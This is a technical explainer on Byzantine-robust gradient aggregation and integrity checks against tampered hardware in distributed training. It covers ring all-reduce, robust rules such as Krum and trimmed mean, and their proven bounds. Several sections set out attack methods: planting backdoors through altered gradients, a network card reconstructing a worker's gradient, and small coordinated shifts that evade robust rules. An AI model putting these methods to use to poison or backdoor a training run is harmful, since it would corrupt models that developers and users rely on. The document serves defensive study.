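# Byzantine-Robust Gradient Aggregation and Integrity Checks Against Tampered Accelerators, Network Cards and Switches

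## How are gradients combined, and where can hardware alter them?

Data-parallel training is the standard way to train a large neural network on many machines. Each machine, or group of machines, holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After each step the copies pool their results, so that all start the next step with the same parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that make up the model). Pooling makes the method fast, but it also spreads a false number from one faulty or doctored chip to every copy.

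Engineers call this pooling "gradient aggregation". Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average with a rule that limits how far a few false contributions can move the result. Integrity checks test whether the machines added correctly and whether the copies still match. Researchers designed most of these methods for computers that fail at random, or for strangers training a model together over the internet. Hardware altered on purpose poses a different threat, because it can give a model one particular behaviour while everything else looks normal. How well these methods protect against it depends on what the hardware can access.

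### One step of data-parallel training

A gradient is a vector with one number for each parameter. It gives the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the error on a batch of training data. A single chip computes gradients far too slowly to train a large model. According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one graphics processor (GPU) would need more than three years to process a trillion tokens (word fragments) with a model of about 1.3 billion parameters.

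Data-parallel training divides the work among n workers, each with a complete replica of the model. In one step, worker i takes its own batch of data and computes a gradient gᵢ. An operation called all-reduce then adds the n gradients and gives every worker the same sum, and every worker applies the same update:

x_new = x_old − (η / n) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here x is the vector of parameters and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, but they start from the same sum. The replicas begin with the same parameters and make the same change, so they stay identical. Avesani and colleagues give an example in which eight GPUs train a model of 128 million parameters. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens and then joins one all-reduce over 256 megabytes of gradient, at two bytes per parameter.

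Taking the plain average of n gradients gives no protection against a false one. An attacker who controls worker 1 and knows or can guess the other gradients can make the average equal any vector u by sending n·u − (g₂ + … + gₙ), because the other terms cancel. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that one malicious worker in ordinary parallel training can shift the mean in any direction. However, an error e in one gradient moves the average by only e/n, so with 128 workers the error must be 128 times as large as the shift the attacker wants. Robust rules work by limiting this kind of exaggeration.

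### A ring all-reduce with four workers

Most large systems add gradients without a central machine. One common method is the ring all-reduce. In an example with four workers, A to D, and a model with four parameters, each worker's gradient has four entries. A sends to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 4, 1) | (3, 1, 2, 0) |
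| After round 1 | entry 4: 1 | entry 1: 3 | entry 2: 1 | entry 3: 6 |
| After round 2 | entry 3: 6 | entry 4: 4 | entry 1: 6 | entry 2: 2 |
| After round 3 | entry 2: **4** | entry 3: **7** | entry 4: **5** | entry 1: **9** |

In the first phase, called reduce-scatter, workers pass partial sums around the ring. For entry 1, A sends its value, 1, to B. B adds its own 2 and sends 3 to C, C adds 3 and sends 6 to D, and D adds 3 to get the finished sum, 9. Entries 2, 3 and 4 are summed the same way at the same time, starting from B, C and D respectively, so every link is in use. After three rounds, each worker holds one finished sum, shown in bold in the table.

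In the all-gather phase, the workers pass the finished sums around the ring without adding to them. D passes the 9 to A, which keeps a copy and passes it to B, which keeps a copy and passes it to C. After the three rounds of this phase, all four workers hold (9, 4, 7, 5). Dividing by four gives the average.

In a real run, each "entry" is a chunk of many millions of numbers. With n workers, each worker sends 2(n−1)/n times the size of the gradient, which is 1.5 times for four workers and approaches twice for many. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces these steps through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between its GPUs. The GPUs add the numbers, and the network cards only move packets between servers. The GPU that makes the last addition for a chunk copies the result into its own output and forwards it in one operation. That GPU is therefore the only source of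 the finished sum for its chunk, and the other GPUs accept the sum without checking it.

How far an error spreads depends on where it enters the ring. If C adds 10 too much in round 2, D finishes entry 1 with 19 instead of 9, and all four workers apply 19. If A instead corrupts the correct 9 while forwarding it in the all-gather phase, B and C get the wrong number while A and D keep the right one, so the workers' copies of the model no longer match.

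### Parameter servers and switches that add

The parameter server is an alternative to the ring. In *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, Li, Andersen and colleagues present it as a general framework in which worker nodes hold the data and server nodes maintain the shared parameters. In the usual synchronous version, each worker sends its gradient to the server, which combines the gradients, and the workers download the updated parameters. Because the server receives every gradient separately, it can compare them before combining them. The ring never brings the separate gradients together in one place. This is a large part of why robust rules, most of which were designed for a trusted server, are awkward to fit into an ordinary training cluster. However, as Gorbunov and colleagues note, the server's traffic grows with the number of workers until it cannot keep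 up.

In-network aggregation moves the addition into the switch. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (Sapio, Canini and colleagues, 2019) describes SwitchML, which programs an Ethernet switch to sum the workers' updates packet by packet and send the result back to all of them. Each worker sends its gradient once and receives the sum once, so with four workers and the 256-megabyte gradient above, it transfers 256 megabytes each way, compared with 384 in a ring. SwitchML made training up to 5.5 times faster on the paper's benchmark models. NVIDIA sells a form of in-network aggregation called SHARP, and Hu and colleagues describe how NCCL can offload additions to SHARP-capable network switches or to the NVLink switches that connect GPUs inside a server.

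### When one replica fills many chips

So far we have treated each worker as one chip. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit on one chip, so engineers split each replica across several. Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different chips, and each chip passes its activations (intermediate results) to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across chips.

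Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 128 data-parallel groups at that scale, so each replica of the model spans about 128 GPUs. If the split is even, each GPU computes the gradient for 1/128 of the parameters, or around three billion. It then adds its gradient values to those from the 127 GPUs that hold the same slice in the other replicas.

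One altered chip can make the whole gradient of its replica suspect. By the arithmetic above, it directly supplies only a 128th of the average, for a 128th of the model. But if it passes false activations to the next stage, every later chip in that replica computes its gradient correctly but from false inputs, and the error signal sent back through the pipeline is wrong as well. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of pipeline-parallel training with some malicious participants, spread a 0.6-billion-parameter model over 128 devices. It found that the same kind of tampering, such as faint noise, could severely disrupt training when applied to activations but make little difference when applied to gradients. The experiments measured damage to training in general, so they do not show that false activations are also better for planting one chosen behaviour.

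Chu and colleagues trained Llama 3 with fully sharded data parallelism, which also divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the data-parallel workers. Each chip updates only its own shard, and its counterparts must fetch the new weights from it before they can use them. Each parameter's new value therefore comes from a single chip, and if that value is wrong, every replica receives it.

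### What each component can reach

Hardware can falsify the input to the sum (a worker contributes a wrong gradient), the sum itself (correct inputs are added or forwarded incorrectly), or the update after the sum (a chip receives the correct total but writes wrong weights). Gorbunov and colleagues call the first two gradient attacks and aggregation attacks, respectively. Both can have the same effect on the model, since a false sum S + e is equivalent to a worker sending gᵢ + e. They need different defences, because inspecting the inputs does not reveal errors in the addition, and even a perfect audit of the addition does not reveal a false input.

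| Component | Data within its reach | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Its training batch, its part of the weights, activations and gradient, its neighbour's partial sums, the finished sum | Input, sum and update |
| Network card | All that its server exchanges with other servers; GPU buffers, where it has direct access | Numbers on their way in or out, so the input or the sum; possibly more through memory access |
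| Ordinary switch | The packets that cross it: partial sums, finished sums and, with sharding, weights | Any of these in transit |
| Aggregating switch | The separate contribution of each worker attached to it | The sum, for all workers or for some |

The accelerator is by far the best placed to alter gradients. It is the only component in the table that normally processes the training examples, so a circuit or firmware inside it could act only when a particular pattern appears in the data. In a ring, it also adds the gradients.

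A network card handles less, but in the ring above, B's card handles enough to reconstruct B's whole gradient. It receives a partial sum of 1 for entry 1 and sends 3, so B contributed 2. It receives 1 and sends 4 for entry 4, receives 6 and sends 7 for entry 3, and sends 0 for entry 2 without receiving a partial sum first. Subtraction therefore gives B's gradient, (2, 0, 1, 3), apart from rounding error in practice. Changing an outgoing number has the same result as changing B's gradient. Hu and colleagues explain that with GPUDirect RDMA, the card also reads and writes a buffer in GPU memory directly, bypassing the server's processor and main memory. Whether an altered card could reach memory outside that buffer depends on how strictly the server limits access.

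An ordinary switch can do the same subtraction for any worker whose incoming and outgoing traffic both pass through it, and one well-placed switch may serve many workers. The error-detecting codes on packets catch accidental damage but do little to prevent tampering, because they contain no secret and a device that changes a packet can compute a new code. Encryption between the accelerators would hide the contents from cards and ordinary switches, and an authentication code with a secret key would expose changes. Neither works easily with an aggregating switch, which needs the plain numbers to add them. An aggregating switch also needs no subtraction, because each worker attached to it sends it a whole gradient, and no other part of the system has all the inputs needed to check the sum. In a hierarchy of such switches, the upper ones receive only subtotals.

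A targeted attack is harder to mount from a network card or switch, because these devices carry gradients and sometimes weights but usually no training examples. The attacker would need another way to work out which change to those values produces the behaviour they want, such as a calculation prepared in advance from a copy of the model.

### Byzantine workers

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through fault or malice. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine, and most guarantees hold only while f stays below some fraction of n, at best one half. In the typical definition used by Gorbunov and colleagues, Byzantine workers can deviate from the protocol arbitrarily, can collude, and know everything except the honest workers' private keys and the workings of the shared random-number generator. They make up less than half of the total, and the set is fixed for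 the whole run. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, let the set change at random in every step. They regard that as the strongest form of attack because the server cannot identify Byzantine workers from their past behavior.

Tampered hardware falls somewhere between these assumptions. The same chips remain altered from day to day, but they can be inactive for most of the run, which leaves little to record.

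Counting f, the number of faulty replicas, is also harder when each replica spans 128 chips. Suppose an attacker gets altered chips into the supply of a cluster of 128 replicas with 128 chips each, and that they end up in random places. If 1% of the chips are bad, the chance that a given replica contains none is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. About 72% of replicas would then contain at least one, which puts f well past half of n, the total number of replicas. About 90 bad chips out of 16,384 would be enough to reach half. This is the pessimistic count, which assumes that each bad chip spoils its replica's whole gradient. If each bad chip falsifies only its own slice of the gradient, f should be counted separately for each slice, and on average only slightly more than one of the 128 contributions to a slice would be false.

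### Faults, sabotage and targeted manipulation

By design, the Byzantine definition does not depend on motive, though motive matters a good deal when judging a defence. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) attributes the behaviour to "unintentional system malfunctions or orchestrated attacks".

Random hardware faults are common enough to measure. Silent data corruption is a wrong hardware result that raises no error signal. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs with this problem from ByteDance's production clusters. It cites Meta's figures for training on 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed roughly every 2.78 hours and silent corruption in a GPU caused 1.4% of failures, or about one every eight days. Some of the faulty GPUs in the study crashed the program. Others let training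 continue but produced sudden spikes in the loss (the measure of error that training tries to lower). In one case, the team started ten runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and the loss spiked in six of them, at different points. When the team replayed the workload in which the problem was first detected, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100% on some GPUs to 0.000001% on others. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Random faults are not aimed at particular calculations, and any lasting damage they do is not deliberately hidden from the loss curve, as an attacker's could be.

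A saboteur aims to stop the model from learning or to make it worse. Much of the theory of robust aggregation addresses this threat, and its guarantees typically concern convergence, meaning that training still reduces the error. A saboteur who does only slight harm can be hard to catch, but severe harm eventually shows up as poor model performance.

Targeted manipulation leaves a model's ordinary performance intact. The usual example is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack on robust aggregation in which the same method, limited changes spread over many parameters, can "interfere with or backdoor" the training. A proof that training converges, or a healthy loss curve, does little to rule out a backdoor, since a model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still carry one.

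*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates in software what an attacker with access to the gradients can do. It describes a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running and training models. The extension reaches the gradients after the chip has computed them and before the optimizer uses them. An accomplice puts an image with an invisible marker into the training data. When the extension detects the marker, it scales up the gradient from that image and replays it in later batches. With a single poisoned image, the backdoor succeeded over 97% of the time on three standard image datasets, and malware scanners did not flag the extension. An accelerator has at least as much access to the gradients, but this experiment doesn't show whether firmware or circuitry could recognize poisoned data and replay its gradient unnoticed at the scale of a language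 model.

### What is publicly known

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using an accelerator, network card or switch to alter training gradients. Li, Xiao and Skoglund mention malicious firmware and supply-chain backdoors as possible causes of Byzantine behaviour, but describe no incident. Zheng and colleagues trace the corruption from the defective GPUs at ByteDance to ageing and wear, and describe no sign of intent. The precedents that Rahaman and colleagues cite, the backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils and the compromise of the LiteLLM package, were attacks on software.

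The closest hardware demonstration is a laboratory attack on an already trained model. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a hidden circuit added to a commercial machine-learning accelerator. The circuit stays inactive until someone programs it after installation. It then replaces a few parameters whenever the chip runs the target model, which in the test was a traffic-sign recogniser. Changing 30 parameters, 0.069% of the total, was enough for a reliable backdoor, and the circuit enlarged the accelerator by 0.24% without slowing it down. The experiment shows that a chip can hide such a mechanism, but it did not involve gradients, so whether one could steer a training run remains an open question.

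The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against tampering than it seems. Engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks looking for a bug in their own code before they suspected a faulty GPU, even though those faults caused crashes and visible spikes. A targeted change that worked as intended would cause neither, so nobody would have started looking for it.

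## How do robust aggregation rules limit a corrupted worker?

One false gradient can move the plain average anywhere, because the average includes every worker's gradient in full, however extreme. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no other fixed weighting does better. If the server gives a corrupted worker's gradient a small weight, the worker can send a larger gradient to compensate. A weight of zero would work, but the server would need to know in advance which worker is corrupted. A rule that limits false gradients therefore has to treat each gradient according to how it compares with the others.

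### One parameter, eight workers

In this example, for one entry of the gradient, seven honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. An eighth, corrupted worker sends either 100 or 1.2, the highest honest value. The table shows the result of several rules in each case.

| Rule | False value 100 | False value 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.4 | 1.03 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
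| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Multi-Krum (averaging 7 of 8) | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Centered clipping (start 1.0, radius 0.3) | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The median of eight numbers is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth in order, and both are 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other six, which gives 6.2/6, or 1.03. Both results would be the same if the corrupted worker sent a million instead of 100. The trimmed mean's small error comes from dropping the honest 0.8 along with the false value.

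Krum and Multi-Krum do worse when a corrupted worker sends a plausible false gradient than when it sends an extreme one, which is easy to exclude. A plausible value falls within the range of the honest workers' gradients, so it stays in and shifts the result.

### The rules

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median rule returns the median of the n values the workers sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest of those values and averages the rest. Both need n > 2f.

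The geometric median treats each gradient as a point in a space with one dimension per model parameter. It returns the point y that minimizes the sum of distances ‖y − g₁‖ + … + ‖y − gₙ‖. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median. Each gradient pulls on y with the same strength at any distance, so a corrupted gradient can't pull harder by being farther away. The rule requires n > 2f. No formula gives y directly, so programs approximate it iteratively.

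Krum picks one worker's gradient and uses it unchanged. Choosing the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others might seem enough, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two corrupted workers can defeat this. One sends a vector so far away that it drags the centre of the whole group with it, and the other sends a vector at the new centre and wins. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. The score of worker i is

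s(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients gⱼ closest to gᵢ

and the rule returns the gradient with the lowest score. It needs n > 2f + 2. In the example, each value has five neighbours that count. When the false value is 1.2, the honest 1.1 has three neighbours at 1.0 and two at 1.2, for a score of 0.05. The values at 1.0 score 0.06, so Krum returns 1.1. The corrupted worker did not have to win the selection itself, because its vote for the upper end of the range was enough to make an honest outlier look central.

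Krum uses only one gradient, which wastes the work of all the other replicas. Multi-Krum averages m gradients instead. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, the server picks a gradient with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats until it has m, which requires n > 2f + 2 + m. The version now in common use scores all the gradients once and averages the m with the lowest scores, where m can be as large as n − f.

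Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in 2018, combines the two approaches. It runs Krum or a similar rule repeatedly to select n − 2f gradients. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. The second stage is needed because a gradient can be close to the others overall and still contain a large error in one entry. Bulyan has a stricter requirement, n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine.

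Centered clipping does not exclude anyone. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a reference vector v, normally the result of the previous step, and compute

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − v‖)

The rule counts a gradient in full if it is within distance τ of v. If a gradient is farther away, the rule shortens its difference from v to length τ, so f corrupted workers can shift the result by at most fτ/n. In the example, the false value of 100 counts as 1.3 and moves the result by 0.3/8.

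The proof for centered clipping covers at most 10% Byzantine workers (n ≥ 10f). Its bound includes a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve. The proof shows that the error shrinks as the number of attackers falls, but gives little indication of the error's actual size. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives a much smaller bound for a closely related rule, which needs n > 3f.

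### The robustness condition

These rules work in different ways, so researchers needed a common measure. The one in general use comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let ḡ be the average of the n − f honest gradients and F the result of the rule. The rule is robust with coefficient κ if

‖F − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖², summing over the honest workers

The left side of the inequality is the rule's squared error, and the right side is κ times the variance of the honest gradients. The inequality must hold for every set of inputs and every choice of which n − f workers are honest, because the server does not know which ones are. No finite κ satisfies it when the rule is the average.

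In the eight-worker example, the spread is 0.10/7, or about 0.014. The bound that Allouah and colleagues prove for the trimmed mean gives κ = 1.17 when n = 8 and f = 1, so its error is at most √(1.17 × 0.014), or about 0.13. The actual error was 0.03. The bound holds even for the worst possible inputs, and most inputs produce smaller errors.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose one of eight workers is corrupted, and seven send 0 while one sends 1. If the corrupted worker sent the 1, the honest gradients are all 0 and their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. If it sent one of the zeros, the honest average is 1/7 and the spread is 6/49. The server receives the same eight numbers in both cases, so the rule must still return 0. Its squared error is then 1/49, one sixth of the spread, so κ must be at least 1/6. The same argument with f ones and n − f zeros gives f/(n − 2f).

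The argument also shows why every rule needs an honest majority. If four workers send 0, four send 1, and up to four may be corrupted, the rule would have to return 0 if the zeros are honest and 1 if the ones are, but it receives the same inputs in both cases. As f approaches half of n, the denominator n − 2f approaches zero and the unavoidable error grows without limit.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they need an honest majority only within each chip's slice of the gradient. Krum scores each replica's gradient as a whole, so a replica with even one bad chip counts towards f, the number of corrupted workers the rule is set to tolerate. All the guarantees assume that whatever computes the rule is honest. Blanchard and colleagues suggest replicating the server to avoid relying on a single machine.

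The next table lists the proven upper bounds on κ, where r = f/(n − 2f). The last column gives their values for 128 replicas, 12 of them corrupted.

| Rule | Needs | Bound on κ | 12 of 128 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | n > 2f | 6r(1 + r) | 0.77 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | n > 2f | 4(1 + r)² | 4.98 |
| Krum (counting n − f neighbours, itself included) | n > 2f | 5.83(1 + r) | 6.50 |
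| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | n > 2f | (1 + r)(√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)² | 2.53 |
| Clipping rule of Gaucher and colleagues | n > 3f | 2f/(n − 3f) | 0.26 |
| Lower limit for any rule | n > 2f | r | 0.12 |

For the trimmed mean and the clipping rule, the bound falls towards zero as the share of corrupted workers falls. The bounds for the medians and Krum do not, and a better proof could not change this. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, half of the honest workers send −1 and half send +1, and one corrupted worker sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the spread is 1, but most workers now send +1, so a median or Krum returns 1. The squared error equals the spread even with a million honest workers.

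Engineers had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum because it trained better in experiments, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They define κ* as the smallest coefficient for which the robustness condition holds, so every rule has exactly one, and bound it from above and below. The proof of the upper bound uses two facts. The gradients that Multi-Krum selects have low scores, on average no more than twice the honest spread. Any gradient with a low score must also lie near the honest average, because at least n − 2f of its n − f nearest neighbours are honest.

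Averaging improves the upper bound only once m is large enough. When very few workers are corrupted, the threshold for m is about 17% of n. With 12 corrupted workers out of 128, the formula gives a threshold of 49, and for smaller m the bound is the same as Krum's.

The analysis corrects earlier claims that bounds of this kind were tight, but its own upper and lower bounds still differ. With 12 of 128 workers corrupted, κ* lies between 0.46 and 2.53 for Multi-Krum with m = 116, and between 1.19 and 6.50 for Krum. Because these ranges overlap, the theory does not yet prove that Multi-Krum's worst case is better than Krum's. With no corrupted workers, averaging all n gradients makes no error, yet the upper bound for Multi-Krum is 1 instead of 0.

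### Why a guarantee tied to the spread leaves room for error

Every bound in the table is a multiple of the spread among honest gradients. If all honest gradients were identical, any of these rules would return their exact average. When they differ, a server that has only the gradients cannot distinguish an honest gradient from a false one that is about as far from the average. A stricter rule doesn't help, because it would also discard honest gradients and so introduce error.

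Blanchard and colleagues' original guarantee for Krum holds only while the true gradient is longer than η times the typical length of the noise in one worker's gradient, where η depends on n and f. By their formula, η is about 24 for 12 corrupted workers out of 128. If the noise and the gradient had the same length, each worker would need a batch more than 580 times larger to meet the condition. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a good solution, so the condition eventually fails. Their proof therefore shows only that training reaches a region where the error surface is "almost flat". Inside that region, the corrupted workers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

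The condition on κ also limits only the total length of the error, not how it is distributed across parameters, which matters when an attacker wants to cause one specific behaviour. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and the honest values for each have standard deviation σ. Even with κ at its lower limit of 0.12, the error can be 0.34σ in every parameter, or almost 11σ in each of one million parameters if it is concentrated there. For the trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median, Allouah and colleagues prove bounds on each parameter separately, which rules out such concentrated errors. With the trimmed mean in the table, no parameter can be off by more than 0.88σ. The guarantees for Krum, the geometric median and clipping include no such limit.

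### Why honest gradients differ

Honest workers' gradients differ for two reasons. Each worker uses a different random batch, which causes sampling noise. Their data may also come from different sources, as when hospitals or phones train a model together without sharing records, and then their gradients would differ even without that noise. In a data centre, engineers can shuffle one dataset across all the workers, which leaves mainly the sampling noise.

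Gradient noise is often skewed, which hurts some aggregation rules even when no worker is corrupted. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a distribution in which most values are a little above 1 and a few are much larger. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is 1.26, and adding more workers does not close the gap.

They then trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data in which each class was half as common as the one before. There were 16 honest workers, no attackers, and one image per worker in each step. Rules based on the median or geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because gradients from the rarer classes looked like outliers. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to this accuracy. Larger batches largely fix the problem when the data are shuffled. But the experiment shows that a robust rule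 may reject a correct gradient from an unusual batch because it looks like a false one, which matters for language models because their training data contain many rare subjects.

### Worker momentum

The spread sets the room for error, so one way to strengthen every rule at once is to shrink the spread. The remedy in *Learning from History* is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

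mᵢ = (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ(previous step)

With β = 0.9, each worker's momentum averages roughly its last ten gradients. Sampling noise is independent from step to step, so it partly cancels, and the variance falls to a tenth or less. A false shift that points the same way each time does not cancel, so it becomes easier to detect. To stay within the spread of honest workers, an attacker must make the shift about three times smaller, or about ten times smaller at β = 0.99. Ordinary training also uses momentum, but usually applies it after summing the workers' gradients, when it can no longer help tell the workers apart.

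Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some memory of this kind is necessary. If a rule ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps, as the plain median, trimmed mean and Krum do, small errors can add up over time. In the worst case, the error relative to the best solution never falls below an amount proportional to δσ², where δ is the Byzantine share of the workers and σ² the sampling variance. With worker momentum and a robust rule, the average squared length of the true gradient over T steps shrinks in proportion to √((σ²/T)(1/n + δ)), which goes to zero if the workers' data are alike. Adding workers reduces the 1/n term but not δ, so past a certain point a larger cluster with the same share of attackers gains little.

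The proof requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the lower limit applies to every algorithm if the set of Byzantine workers can change at every step, as Li, Xiao and Skoglund allow. Altered chips stay altered, which fits the assumption, but if a cluster moved chips between replicas after a restart, a worker's history would no longer come from the chips it is using.

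In the experiments, 25 workers trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Five of them sent false gradients, except in one attack, where 11 did. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and centered clipping came close to the accuracy of training without attackers against the two strongest attacks. The tests measured only accuracy. The same paper describes backdoor attacks as a separate problem and leaves it open.

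### Bucketing and mixing

Momentum averages away sampling noise but not lasting differences in the workers' data. To handle these differences, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes shuffling the gradients, averaging them in small buckets of s, and applying the robust rule to the bucket averages. These averages have s times less variance than the individual gradients. However, one false gradient corrupts its whole bucket, so the corrupted share of the rule's inputs can rise by up to a factor of s.

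If 128 workers are grouped in pairs and 12 of them are corrupted, up to 12 of the 64 buckets contain a corrupted worker, so the corrupted share can rise from 9% to 19%. By the bounds in the table, and measured against the original spread, κ falls from 4.98 to about 3.4 for the medians but rises from 0.77 to about 1.2 for the trimmed mean. Pairing helps rules whose bounds are about as large with a few attackers as with many.

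Bucketing helped substantially where the medians had been failing. In a test with 20 honest workers, no attackers, and imbalanced data divided unequally among the workers, the plain average reached 98.7% accuracy on handwritten digits. Buckets of two raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% and the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3%.

Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky shuffle in bucketing can make the rule perform worse. Their deterministic alternative, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, itself included, before applying a robust rule. They tested both methods on handwritten digits under five kinds of attack, using 17 workers, 4 of them corrupted, with very unequal data. Without attackers, accuracy was 98%. The trimmed mean fell to 27% under its worst attack, even though it has the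 best guarantee of the four rules they tested. Bucketing raised this to 43% and mixing to 79%. Krum rose from 10%, no better than guessing, to 36% with bucketing and 70% with mixing.

The proof guarantees a smaller improvement from mixing than the experiment showed. Mixing changes the bound from κ to 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which is clearly better when one of 128 workers is corrupted but almost no better for the median when 12 are.

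### Training with an inexact gradient

Allouah and colleagues extend the bound on one step to a whole training run, for workers that compute gradients without sampling noise. After T steps, the squared length of the true gradient at the best point found is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. G² bounds how much the honest workers' gradients differ because of their data. More training shrinks only the second term. No algorithm can avoid an error of the order of (f/n)G².

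Gaucher and colleagues show that this is a case of a more general problem. Mathematicians have long studied gradient descent with an inexact gradient, whose squared error is at most

ζ² + α · ‖true gradient‖²

for constants ζ² and α. Suppose the spread of the honest gradients is at most G² + B²‖true gradient‖², so that workers may disagree more when the gradient is large. A robust rule with coefficient κ then provides an inexact gradient with ζ² = κG² and α = κB². Existing theorems apply directly, with no need to mention attackers. For simple bowl-shaped error surfaces, they give a final excess error of at most κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)), where μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. With a good rule and few enough attackers, this matches the best possible result up to a constant factor.

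An honest majority is not always enough, because the corrupted share can be at most 1/(B² + 2), which is one half when B is zero but only 10% when B² is 8. Accelerated methods need fewer rounds of communication, and Gaucher and colleagues reach the same final error with acceleration, but in the worst case it tolerates fewer attackers. Leaving out constant factors, if the bowl-shaped loss is 100 times steeper in one direction than in another, ordinary gradient descent tolerates about 1% corrupted workers and the accelerated version about 0.1%.

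Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped loss surfaces, so these figures are a guide at best. The definition of an inexact gradient also limits only the size of the error at each step, so the error can point in the same chosen direction every time.

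## Why do small, coordinated changes get past robust rules?

An attacker can get false gradients past a rule that discards outliers by keeping them within the range of the honest ones. If several corrupted workers shift their gradients in the same direction, a robust rule may give those workers more influence than a plain average would.

Suppose five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and three corrupted workers all send 0.8. The honest average is 1.0. Sorted, the eight values are four 0.8s, then 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth values, or 0.85. The trimmed mean drops three values from each end and averages the other two, which also gives 0.85. The plain average is 0.925, so its error is half as large. The false values have three eighths of the weight in the plain average, but the median depends only on the middle of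 the sorted list, which they have moved to the low end of the honest range.

Nobody could identify the false values by inspecting these eight numbers, because an honest worker sent 0.8 too.

### How large a change stays hidden

In 2019, *A Little Is Enough* described an attack that changes many parameters slightly. Defences at the time assumed that an attacker had to change at least one parameter a lot. The attack sets the size of each change in units of σ, the standard deviation of that parameter's values across workers.

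In the paper's example, the attacker has corrupted 24 of 50 workers. A majority is 26, so the attacker controls the median if two honest workers are even further out than the false value. If the values follow a bell curve, the attacker looks for the point with 48/50, or 96%, of the curve below it, which is 1.75σ above the average. All 24 corrupted workers then send the average plus 1.75σ for every parameter.

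That count is slightly too high, because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one worker. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) states the formula using only the honest workers, which gives about 1.43σ. For 12 corrupted replicas out of 128, the same formula gives only about 0.11σ.

A shift of 0.11σ is hard to see in one step because the average of 116 honest gradients has a random error of about 0.09σ. But random errors point in a different direction each time and largely cancel, so over 10,000 steps they add up to about 9σ, while a constant shift of 0.11σ adds up to 1,100σ. Honest gradients counteract a drift that raises the training error, so the parameters would not move that far in a harmful direction. They do much less against a drift that affects only inputs absent from the honest data.

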